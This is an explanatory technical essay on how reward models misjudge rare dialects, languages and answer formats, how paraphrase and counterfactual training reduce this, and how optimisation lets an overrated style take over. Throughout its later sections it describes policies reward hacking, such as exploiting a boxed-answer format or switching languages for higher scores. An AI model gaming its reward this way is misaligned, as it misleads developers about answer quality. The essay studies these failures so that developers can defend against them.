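| Type of problem | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All of these differences were small compared with the spread of the scores (effect sizes of at most 0.25), and the one for mathematics could be due to chance. Every reward model favoured the standard version on some types of problem and the dialect on others. The model that a reward model was built on also mattered. Of two reward models from the research institute Ai2, the one built on the untuned Llama 3.1 8B favoured the standard version by 0.41 on average, while the one built on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B favoured the dialect by 0.19.

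These results are compatible with those of Mire and colleagues, because here the dialect was in the question, not the answer. If the wording of a question shifts the scores of all its answers equally, their ranking stays the same. Such a shift would matter to a developer who compared scores across questions, for example by rejecting every answer below a fixed threshold.

Elle also scored single tokens as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens that occurred only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 higher on average than tokens that occurred only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". A simple penalty for unusual words would have had the opposite effect. But "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any variety of English, so the difference may be due more to the words' meanings than to their dialect. The study did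 not measure how often the dialect occurred in the preference data, and it trained no models.

### The same answers in 23 languages

Large differences in frequency are easier to find among languages than among answer styles. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested four reward models and several prompted language-model judges on RewardBench and M-RewardBench, a version of RewardBench with human-checked translations into 22 other languages.

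The table covers 11 of the 23 languages. The accuracies are averages over the four reward models. The last column gives the average score, in standard deviations, of the worse answer in each pair.

| Language | Accuracy, chat | Accuracy, safety | Score of worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.5% | 92.0% | −0.54 |
| Chinese | 87.8% | 84.0% | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 88.0% | 87.0% | −0.38 |
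| French | 89.8% | 88.5% | −0.30 |
| German | 91.5% | 87.5% | −0.13 |
| Russian | 91.8% | 87.5% | +0.07 |
| Ukrainian | 88.3% | 83.0% | +0.21 |
| Hindi | 84.8% | 82.5% | +0.22 |
| Arabic | 85.3% | 82.5% | +0.22 |
| Hebrew | 77.3% | 81.8% | +0.29 |
| Greek | 84.3% | 81.5% | +0.54 |

The reward models were most accurate in English but gave English answers the lowest scores. Across all 23 languages, answers tended to score higher in languages with less text on the web. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order. The amount of web text is a proxy for the base models' training data. The researchers did not measure how much of each language was in the preference data.

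Averages over the four models hide large differences between them. On Hebrew chat, for example, one reward model was right on 97% of pairs and another on 56%, barely better than chance. Each model scored only about 100 answers per language and category, so differences of a few points between languages mean little.

Zhou and colleagues interpret the higher scores as leniency towards less familiar languages. For this part of the study, they used only the worse answer in each pair, because its scores varied more. But in the linear example, bad answers also score higher when the network is less able to detect their faults, and the lower accuracy in Greek, Hebrew and Hindi suggests that this happened to some extent. Scores for the better answers would help to separate the two explanations. If those also rose, the networks were adding a bonus for the language, and if they fell, the networks were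 detecting less of the content.

Poor recognition is unlikely to be the full explanation. With one threshold for all languages, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B accepted 23% of the English answers in the safety category and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although its accuracy fell only from 93% in English to 87% in Ukrainian. One pair of answers in that category responded to the loaded question of why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse answer accepted the premise and scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, though the better answer ranked above it in both languages. A safety filter with a fixed threshold could therefore block the worse answer in English but let its Ukrainian translation through.

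Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy might also learn to raise its reward by switching languages. They didn't test this directly, because they translated the prompts along with the answers. A Greek answer could score quite differently after an English question than after a Greek one. The fixed-prompt experiment that Mire and colleagues ran on dialect would be easy to repeat for languages.

These errors run in the opposite direction from those in the single-word study, where rarer words usually scored lower. Both patterns can hold at once. Zhou and colleagues found that, within a single language, chat answers mostly scored lower when the base model gave them lower probability, but answers scored higher in languages where the base model gave them lower probability. They used the probability of the whole answer, which also falls with length, so the pattern within a language may partly reflect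 a bias against long answers. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't determine whether an answer scores too high or too low.

Reward models may be getting more accurate outside English. In 2025, *mR3* described existing reward models as weaker in other languages than in English. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, did better on M-RewardBench than the models in the benchmark's original paper. But a model with better average accuracy could still give generally higher scores in some languages than in others, because accuracy only compares answers within the same language.

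### Styles that the user asks for

The benchmark *RMGAP* tests whether a reward model can pick the answer whose style fits the request. Each item has four answers in different styles and a separate request for each. The 1,097 items cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Seven language models wrote the answers to fit style profiles that had to differ by at least eight steps in total across the five dimensions, so the contrasts are strong. In one item about the definition of armed robbery, a terse, highly formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one goes with a request for something to tell teenagers at a safety workshop.

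The best of 24 reward models chose the right answer in 69.97% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With four answers to choose from, the highest accuracy was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. This task is harder because the right answer has to beat three others. If those three comparisons were independent, 70% accuracy on each would give 34% overall, so the errors must cluster in certain items.

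A reward model that always gave the same style the highest score would do no better than chance on this test. If it always favored the formal answer, for example, it would be right for the one request that called for formality and wrong for the other three. The results therefore suggest that current reward models adjust to the requested style, but often not enough to outweigh other influences on their scores.

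The benchmark was not designed to test rarity and doesn't measure how often its style profiles occur in preference data. A reward model can fail even on a common style if its score doesn't reflect the request for that style. Low accuracy on the benchmark also doesn't mean that a reward model would give bad advice a high score, because all four answers are supposed to be acceptable in content.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests something similar with personal requirements. It pairs answers that are both of good general quality, but only one of which addresses what a particular user cares about. The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%. Some errors were unavoidable because the reward models normally saw the question without the user's history. As with RMGAP, the result does not show how the models treat rare styles, and the answers differed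 mainly in content.

### Changing the share and training again

These studies all tested finished reward models, except for the experiments in the later study by Christian and colleagues. Such tests can show that an error exists, but not how much of it comes from scarcity, because rare styles also differ from common ones in many other ways. African American Language, for example, is scarce in preference data, but it also faces prejudice from annotators, and careless readers can mistake it for misspelt standard English. Measuring the effect of scarcity requires changing the amount of data in a style and retraining the reward model.

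In their 2026 experiments with Llama and Gemma, Christian and colleagues varied the training data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, and the difference between the reward models shrank as the data grew. Reward models from another developer still showed a striking difference after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that developer used a training method meant to preserve the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings. Adding data gives every style more examples without changing any style's share. The experiments therefore suggest that the number of examples matters, but they don't isolate the effect of a style's share.

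*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) varied the ratio between two groups of users in the preference data and measured a single reward model's accuracy on each group. The model failed to capture the smaller group's preferences. *PAFO* (2026) addresses the same problem, that a reward model trained on everyone's data tends to learn what the majority likes. It trains that model further on the minority's comparisons alone, which produces a separate reward model for the minority.

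In these cases the share is known, but the groups want different things. If 90% of users prefer answer a and 10% prefer answer b, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(90/10), or about 2.2, in favour of a. The reward model then ranks the pair wrongly for every user in the minority, and ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change the gap. The missed-dose advice involves no such conflict, because a single reward function can score it correctly in every style. A network that recognises the advice may need few or no examples of a rare style. The harm to a minority with different preferences is therefore a poor guide to the harm from a rare style.

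A direct test of whether scarcity causes these errors would keep the content and the total number of comparisons fixed and change only the wording. A developer could have fluent speakers rewrite part of a large set of comparisons in a chosen dialect, so that the dialect made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. The developer would then train several reward models at each share, measure their accuracy within the dialect, and compare their scores for good and bad dialect answers with their scores for the same answers in standard English. The results could also depend on whether the training data compared dialect answers only with each other or also with standard ones, since only mixed pairs provide direct evidence about the score offset between the two. If the errors shrank steadily as the share rose, scarcity would be a cause, but if they were just as large at 10% as at 0.1%, the cause would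 have to be the annotators' choices or the base model.

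## Paraphrase and format tests, and training for consistent scores

Testing directly whether rarity causes errors requires retraining reward models on different amounts of dialect, which takes a lot of compute. It takes much less to rewrite the answers in an existing test without changing their content and check whether a finished reward model still ranks them correctly. This can show that form affects the scores, though not that rarity causes the errors. It also suggests training the model to give similar scores to different wordings of the same answer.

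### Changing one answer or both

A reward model may be right to give an answer a lower score after a rewrite, so Wu and colleagues rewrote both answers in a pair and compared rankings instead of raw scores. When both answers move to the same new style, any justified deduction for that style cancels, so the ranking should stay the same. If the ranking changes, the model has made an error, such as failing to recognise the advice in its new form.

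An unjustified bonus for a style cancels too, so this test can't detect one. To find the bonus, a tester can give the two answers different styles and then swap them. If the better answer scores 3 points higher when it has style A and the other has style B, but only 1 point higher after the swap, the difference in content is worth 2 points and style A is worth 1 point more than style B.

### The 28 transformations

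Wu and colleagues built their test, reWordBench, from RewardBench, in which every pair has a known better answer. Nine of their 28 transformations use fixed templates to make changes such as putting spaces around punctuation or appending a meaningless web address. Ten imitate ordinary variation and noise, such as paraphrases, typing errors and translation into Spanish and back. The other nine are designed for particular tasks, including Python programming and mathematics.

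The researchers tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench as of December 2024. Seven were classifiers, which score each answer, and three were generative, meaning a language model reads both answers and names the better one.

Some transformations had almost no effect. For example, surrounding the text with quotation marks never changed a model's accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more, from 91% to 75% for an 8-billion-parameter classifier from Skywork and from 88% to 80% for the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2. When the researchers replaced Latin letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, a change human readers can't see, InternLM2's accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing. The classifier that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations.

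The Python tests illustrate the difference between changing both answers and changing them in opposite ways. Adding the comment "# bad" after every line of both programs lowered the accuracy of one small classifier, GRM 3B, from 96% to 90%. Adding "# bad" to the correct program and "# good" to the wrong one lowered it to 10%. A model that had merely lost track of the code would have scored about 50%, so the comments must have outweighed the code. (A comment is also a claim about the program, so this isn't purely a change of style, but it doesn't affect what the program does.)

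### Swapping the answer formats in mathematics

In the mathematics pairs of RewardBench, the correct answer always gives its final result in a box made with the typesetting language LaTeX, while the wrong answer always gives its result under the heading "# Answer". In one pair, about an angle of a triangle inscribed in a circle, the correct solution ends with a boxed 76° and the wrong one has 90 under the heading. A reward model could get every such pair right by looking for the box.

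Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the reasoning and the results as they were.

| Reward model | Accuracy, original formats | Accuracy, swapped formats |
|---|---|---|
| GRM 3B | 93% | 80% |
| GRM 8B | 91% | 86% |
| Skywork-Reward Llama 8B | 95% | 73% |
| URM 8B | 98% | 91% |
| QRM 8B | 55% | 53% |
| InternLM2 20B | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-Reward Gemma 27B | 91% | 71% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B (generative) | 95% | 80% |
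| Skywork-Critic 70B (generative) | 97% | 83% |
| Self-taught evaluator 70B (generative) | 84% | 79% |

Average accuracy fell from 89% to 79%, but the models differed widely. InternLM2 was unaffected, while the accuracy of Skywork-Reward Llama 8B fell by about 22 percentage points, to 73%. If the box simply added a constant to that model's scores, the format decided the ranking in about 22% of pairs, and the difference in content was large enough to outweigh it in the 73% that the model still ranked correctly.

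The raw scores moved in the same direction. Removing the box lowered the rewards for correct answers, and adding it raised the rewards for wrong ones. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have overfitted to the answer formats. They didn't count how often either format occurs in the models' preference data, so the experiment shows that format causes the errors but not whether the format's rarity does.

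### Confidence, and the form of the test itself

Ranking accuracy changes only when a reward model reverses its ranking of a pair. If the predicted probability that the better answer wins falls from 95% to 55%, accuracy stays the same. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the change in this probability for 26 reward models under ten kinds of edits, five that added noise to the prompt and five that restyled the answers. To test whether an average drop could be due to chance, the researchers randomly flipped the signs of the individual changes in probability many times and counted how often a drop at least as large appeared.

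Restyled answers did more harm than noisy prompts. On ordinary chat, replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of the 26 models, and translating the text significantly lowered it for 22. Making the answers longer and more detailed had this effect on only four. Some of the lost confidence may be justified, because the paper introduces the restyled answers as equivalent in meaning but later describes synonym replacement and translation as altering their "semantic core".

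The form of a test can also make a reward model look worse than it is. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on a set of moral judgements. Their accuracy was between 41.7% and 58.5% when each item was presented as the reply to a fixed yes-or-no question, and between 69.3% and 78.7% when the items were rescored with an instruction that matched the task.

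### The paraphrase penalty

To make reward models less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. Their training data, HelpSteer2, contains human ratings of single answers, so their loss has no Bradley-Terry term. A language model, Llama 3 70B, paraphrased each answer, and the loss became

loss = (score of answer − human rating)² + α × (score of answer − score of paraphrase)²

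The first term keeps the answer's score close to its rating, and the second keeps the scores of the two wordings close to each other. The researchers set α to 10. If an answer has a rating of 2 and a score of 2, but its paraphrase scores 3, the first term is 0 and the second is 10. Training can remove this loss by lowering the paraphrase's score to 2.

Plain data augmentation is a simpler way to use the same paraphrases. It copies the human rating to the paraphrase and treats the result as another training example:

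loss = (score of answer − human rating)² + (score of paraphrase − human rating)²

Unlike augmentation, the penalty makes the loss much larger for inconsistent scores than for an error shared by both wordings. Suppose an answer has a rating of 2. If the model gives both wordings a 3, the loss is 2 with augmentation and 1 with the penalty. If it gives them 2.5 and 1.5, the loss is 0.5 with augmentation and 10.25 with the penalty. A model that gave every answer the same score would incur no penalty, so only the ratings prevent that outcome.

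The table shows accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs, followed by accuracy on the transformed pairs.

| Category | Standard training | Augmentation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

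On Chat, accuracy fell by 7.9 points with the penalty, compared with 15.3 for the standard model and 12.2 with augmentation. Of the penalty's 7.4-point improvement over the standard model, 3.1 points came from lower accuracy on the original pairs and only 4.3 from higher accuracy on the transformed pairs. On Safety, the improvement came entirely from lower accuracy on the original pairs, and the penalised model was also less accurate than the standard one on the transformed pairs. This may be because HelpSteer2 has no examples specifically about safety.

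The drop in accuracy on the original pairs may be less serious than it looks, because part of the standard model's accuracy could come from incidental features of the benchmark, such as the boxed answers. A model that stops using these features should score lower. On the transformed inputs, training with the penalty gave the highest accuracy in Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning.

More surprisingly, the training also helped with other transformations. On Chat, the average fall under these went from 15.9 to 8.3 points, although the model had never trained on typing errors or stray web addresses. On Chat Hard, however, the fall under paraphrasing itself only went from 6.6 to 6.4 points. One difference is that training paraphrased only the answers, while the test also paraphrased the prompts.

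Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers from a language model. Another language model then compared the chosen answers, and those picked by the penalised reward model won up to 59% of the time. When the researchers kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the win rates were 58% and 57% on two sets of prompts. A chatbot fine-tuned on the chosen answers won 52% of its comparisons, which could easily be chance because there were at most 250. The judge, Llama 3 70B, had also written the paraphrases, so a human evaluation would be more convincing.

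### Length, jargon and vagueness

The penalty treats any difference in score between two wordings as undesirable. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) instead compares reward models with human readers, who might have good reasons for preferring one version. The study varied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

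For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to increase the feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it again. The researchers compared the two rewrites and discarded the original, because comparing a rewrite with the original would have mixed the effect of a feature such as jargon with the other traits of GPT-4o's writing. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided which version was better.

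Four reward models trained on the same preference data disagreed with this majority in 39.4% of pairs on average. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. They preferred the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The reward models chose the list about nine times in ten, and people chose it at a similar rate.

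Some of the disagreement reflects noise in the human judgements. The reported agreement rates imply that all three readers made the same choice in only about 16% of the length pairs that had a majority, compared with 57% for vagueness. The two answers in a pair can also differ in content as well as style. For example, a vague answer about exercise may omit the claim that exercise lowers the risk of diabetes.

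The researchers looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models chose it 47.5% of the time, which is closer to the annotators' rate than to the test readers' 20.9%. In ordinary data, an answer with jargon may also be more expert or more complete, so annotators can reasonably choose it without liking the jargon. A reward model trained only on their choices may still learn to score jargon highly.

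### Counterfactual training examples

To weaken this link, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, keeping the label the same. In the pairs for jargon, for example, the preferred answer was plain and the worse one was full of jargon. The researchers made 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature and trained the reward models further on them.

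| Feature | Change in how often models prefer it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. For lists, the models already matched human preferences before the training, which overcorrected them.

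This kind of overshoot is likely because the added feature is always in the losing answer, so a reward model can fit the examples better by giving the feature a negative weight. Labelling the same answer with and without jargon as a tie would instead push the weight towards zero. But zero would also be wrong for lists, which the human readers in this experiment usually preferred.

### Newer reward models

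Some reward models released since then also overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (about 171 words) or padded (about 477). An older model was biased towards longer answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that bias, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded than when it was concise.

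Hedging lowered accuracy for all five, by 22.6% on average, when the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers. A hedge changes the content slightly by weakening the claim, but a hesitant correct answer is still better than a confident wrong one.

Fein and colleagues reduced this penalty without retraining. They took the difference between the network's average internal representations of hedged and direct answers as the direction for hedging, and removed that component before the final layer computed the score. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, stayed at 70.1%. The method worked less well for a model's tendency to agree with the user, because that signal was mixed with useful ones.

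In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of the final layer instead. On the hard pairings of RM-Bench, in which the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, five reward models averaged 52.5%, little better than guessing. The edits raised this to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for the better of two retraining methods. However, the method relies on a list of features that the developer names in advance, such as length, confidence and emoji, and that list can't include a rare style nobody has thought of.

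### The paraphraser's own style

Paraphrasing doesn't require anyone to name the features that vary, but the paraphrases are only as varied as the output of the language model that writes them, and language models tend to produce a narrow range of answers. Wu and colleagues told Llama to paraphrase each text "while maintaining the style", so their penalty mostly linked different wordings within one style. It gave the reward model little direct evidence about the offset between formal English and a dialect.

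The gains on typing errors and other unfamiliar changes suggest that some of the consistency carries over. But none of the 28 transformations rewrites an answer in a dialect or a markedly different register. A developer who wanted consistent scores for the double-dose advice in all 1,000 styles would have to check that the paraphraser can write in those styles and that fluent readers find the results natural.

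A paraphrase can also change the content. If "Take two tonight" becomes "You might take two tonight", the penalty teaches the reward model to ignore a real difference in the strength of the advice. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and adds that paraphrases don't reflect the variety of answers a reward model will meet in use.

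Srivastava and colleagues tried two other sources of ties. In one, they attached a pair of existing answers to an unrelated question. Two answers about a missed tablet are equally useless to someone who asked how to bake bread, so neither should score higher because of its formatting. In the other, a language model rewrote the worse answer in a pair to match the content of the better one, while keeping the worse answer's style. This second method can use any style found among the rejected answers, even a rare one, but it can't add a style that is missing from the data.

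They combined the ties with pairs in which a language model had deliberately improved or damaged one aspect of an answer, such as its factual accuracy. These pairs discourage the reward model from becoming consistent by giving everything similar scores. With ties from unrelated questions, one Bradley-Terry reward model improved from 79.1% to 85.5% on RewardBench, although its accuracy on ordinary chat fell by a point. Ties from rewritten answers gave the best results on a reproduction of reWordBench. Paraphrase ties were better than no ties, but were not the best on either benchmark.

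### Differences that readers want to keep

Consistent scores can still be wrong. If a reward model overrates advice to take a double dose, penalizing score differences between paraphrases can spread the high score to every wording the paraphraser produces. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tested robot reward models on reworded instructions, also treats accuracy and robustness as separate properties, since a model can be consistently wrong.

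Forcing consistent scores can also remove a preference that readers share. Suppose people would rate a clear explanation 4 and a clumsy paraphrase of it 3. If only the explanation has a human rating, the penalty pulls both scores towards 4. Augmentation has the same fault because it copies the 4 to the paraphrase.

Some requests call for a particular style, so how consistent scores should be also depends on the request. A developer can allow for this by training the reward model to score two versions of an answer the same only when both suit the request, and by having people rate a sample of the pairs before training on them.

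## What optimisation does with a wrong score on a rare style

A reward model that badly overrates the double-dose advice in one rare style can still be accurate on almost every answer a developer would test it on. The mistake matters once the developer uses the scores to train or steer a policy. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the overrated answer can go from a few in 10,000 answers to most of what the policy writes.

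### The largest of many errors

Suppose the learned scores for the 1,000 styles of the wrong advice have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. All 1,000 styles deserve the same score, so the highest-scoring style is the one with the largest error. The errors average about zero, but the largest is typically about 3.2σ.

| Number of styles | Largest error, on average |
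|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

Real errors are correlated, because a reward model computes its scores from features that many styles share. Suppose that the errors of any two styles have correlation ρ. Each error is then the sum of a part common to all the styles and a part of its own, and only the second part can raise one style's score above the others. The highest-scoring style scores about 3.2σ × √(1 − ρ) above the average one, which is only 1.0σ if ρ = 0.9. If the 1,000 styles instead form ten families and all the styles in a family have the same error, there are only ten distinct errors, and the largest averages 1.5σ.

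The highest-scoring answer can have a large error in its score and still give good advice, because the scores of correct answers have errors too. If correct advice deserves a score of 1.5 and wrong advice −0.5, as before, and σ is 1 for both, the best-scoring wrong answer gets about 2.7 and the best-scoring correct answer gets about 4.7. A developer who took the highest-scoring answer would get sound advice in an odd style.

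Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are unrelated to the true quality of the answers and light-tailed (very large errors are at least exponentially rare), weakening the KL penalty raises true quality along with the learned reward. With heavy-tailed errors, where a few can be far larger than everything else, a policy can have an arbitrarily high learned reward and almost no KL penalty while its answers are no better than before. If the dose scores were exact except that one answer in 2,000 scored 10 points too high, that answer would rank first whatever it advised.

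The researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found distributions that looked mostly normal, which is mildly reassuring. But they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice. For example, if a network can't understand advice written in a dialect, its errors depend on whether the advice is good.

### How an overrated style takes over

Developers add a KL penalty partly to limit the damage from errors like these. Training then tries to maximise

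average of r(y) − β × average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here r(y) is the learned reward of answer y, π(y) is the probability that the policy gives this answer, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the starting model. Both averages are over the policy's own answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy, which came up earlier with typicality bias, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

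where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the first formula, which becomes

β × ln Z − β × average of ln(π(y) / π*(y))

The remaining average is the KL divergence between π and π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no policy can do better than π*. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes π* as the starting model tilted towards high rewards.

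Now suppose that the starting model uses a certain style with probability q, that the reward model overrates this style by d, and that all other answers get the same score. Under the best policy, the odds of the style against everything else are q × exp(d/β) to 1 − q. The style therefore takes more than half of the probability once

d > β × ln((1 − q) / q)

With β = 0.1, a style that starts at q = 0.0003 takes over when d exceeds about 0.81. For a style that starts at one in a million, the threshold is about 1.38. The table shows how abrupt the takeover is.

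| Overrated by | Final share, starting from 0.0003 | Final share, starting from 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3% | 0.015% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 1.0 | 87% | 2.2% |
| 1.4 | 99.7% | 55% |
| 2.0 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

With d = 1, the first style adds 0.0003 to the average scoring error over the starting model's answers and 0.87 to the average over the trained policy's answers. Underrating the same style by 1 would change the policy much less overall, because the other 99.97% of the answers would stay the same.

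GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the same threshold for a pair of answers and check it in a small simulation. The first answer had a reward of 0.75, and the second had a reward of 1.0 but a lower starting probability. The formula predicts that the policy should switch to the second answer when β falls below about 0.132. In the simulation, the first answer was still more probable at β = 0.15, but the second was more probable at β = 0.10.

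The threshold is proportional to β, so a weak penalty gives little protection. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, the one-in-a-million style reaches the threshold with a lead of 0.014, and a lead of 0.1 multiplies its odds by more than 10^43. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. According to Lambert, developers have moved towards a small fixed β or no KL penalty, and the recipes for the recent models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leave the penalty out. He connects the change with rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, which are harder to exploit than a reward model.

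### When a style brings bad advice with it

The threshold assumes that every other answer gets the same score, so it does not distinguish errors about style from errors about content. In the earlier graph of six answers to the dose question, an offset of 3 made even the wrong dialect answer score higher than correct formal advice. With β = 0.1, a policy trained on these scores would switch to the dialect, but its advice would almost always be correct, because the correct dialect answer would still score 2 points more than the wrong one. That gap multiplies the odds in its favour by e^20, or about 485 million.

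The outcome would be different if the reward model overrated the dialect and also couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect advice in it. Suppose that all dialect answers score 3.0, whatever they recommend. The policy again moves to the dialect, but when two answers have equal rewards, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for both, so training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If the starting model recommends the double dose in 30% of its dialect answers, so will the trained policy. Training on common styles alone would have almost eliminated the bad advice.

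In this case the reward model never scores bad advice above good advice in the same style, but its mistakes still defeat the purpose of training.

### The limits of best-of-n

Best-of-n can only return an answer that it has drawn. With n = 1,000, the one-in-a-million style is among the candidates about 0.1% of the time, so best-of-n can return it no more often than that, however much the reward model overrates it. The optimal policy under the KL penalty uses this style 99.8% of the time when β = 0.1 and d = 2. In general, best-of-n can multiply the probability of an answer by at most n, while the factor exp(d/β) has no upper limit.

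That doesn't make a large n safe. Suppose again that 30% of the starting model's answers recommend the double dose, and that a wrong style with share 0.0003 scores above every correct answer. All other scores are right. Best-of-n then gives bad advice when it draws the overrated style or draws no correct answer.

| Candidates drawn | Chance of bad advice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 7 | 0.23% |
| 16 | 0.48% |
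| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

The first few candidates help a great deal, because one of them is almost certain to be correct. After about seven, more candidates mostly increase the chance of finding one in the overrated style. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking for such methods by this kind of turning point, after which the true reward falls while the learned reward still rises.

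*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model suffers from reward hacking when n is large. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more favourable to the method. They judge it by how often its answers win pairwise comparisons, which is closer to how developers train and test reward models. Even by that measure, they find that it remains open to reward hacking.

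### Rare in the data but within reach

A style's share of the preference data, p, limits how large the reward model's error on that style can be while its training error stays low. The style's share of the starting model's answers, q, determines how large that error must be for the style to dominate after optimisation. The risk is therefore greatest when a style is very rare in the preference data but not in the starting model's answers.

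If a style is equally rare in both places, greater rarity makes a takeover only slightly harder. Reducing its share p from 0.0003 to one in a million raises the threshold from 0.81 to 1.38. But the same training error then permits an error 300 times as large on that style, because the permitted error is inversely proportional to p. By this calculation, the rarer style is more dangerous.

The calculation describes the best possible policy, however, and a real training run may never find it. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy has actually produced. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained policies for 200 steps with 512 answers each, or 102,400 answers in total. In a run of that size, a style with a constant share of 0.0003 would appear about 31 times. A one-in-a-million style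 would have only a 10% chance of appearing at all. (The policy may still get there in stages if a hint of the style already earns a little extra reward.)

Some errors are too improbable under the language model for optimisation to reach in practice. Kwa and colleagues used a search algorithm to find token strings that one reward model scored highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but its log-probability under the language model was about −1,340. With β = 0.1, such a string would need a score lead of about 134 to dominate the optimised model's output. Optimisation can far more easily reach errors on a dialect that millions of people write online, because the language model was trained on a lot of it and can produce it fluently, even if annotators have hardly ever compared answers in it.

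A prompt can also make a rare style common. A chatbot that seldom writes like an excitable science teacher will do so in nearly every answer if a developer tells it to.

### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of a reward that spread a verbal habit began with an instruction of this kind. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users had complained that GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

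The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This personality came with instructions to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

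The instructions could explain some of this, but the habit was growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined the training. It compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal stood out. OpenAI had designed it to encourage the Nerdy personality, and it scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

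OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Even so, as mentions of the creatures became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. The formula for π* doesn't predict this, because it applies to each prompt separately, so a reward given under one prompt doesn't change the probabilities under another. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit learned under one prompt can appear under others.

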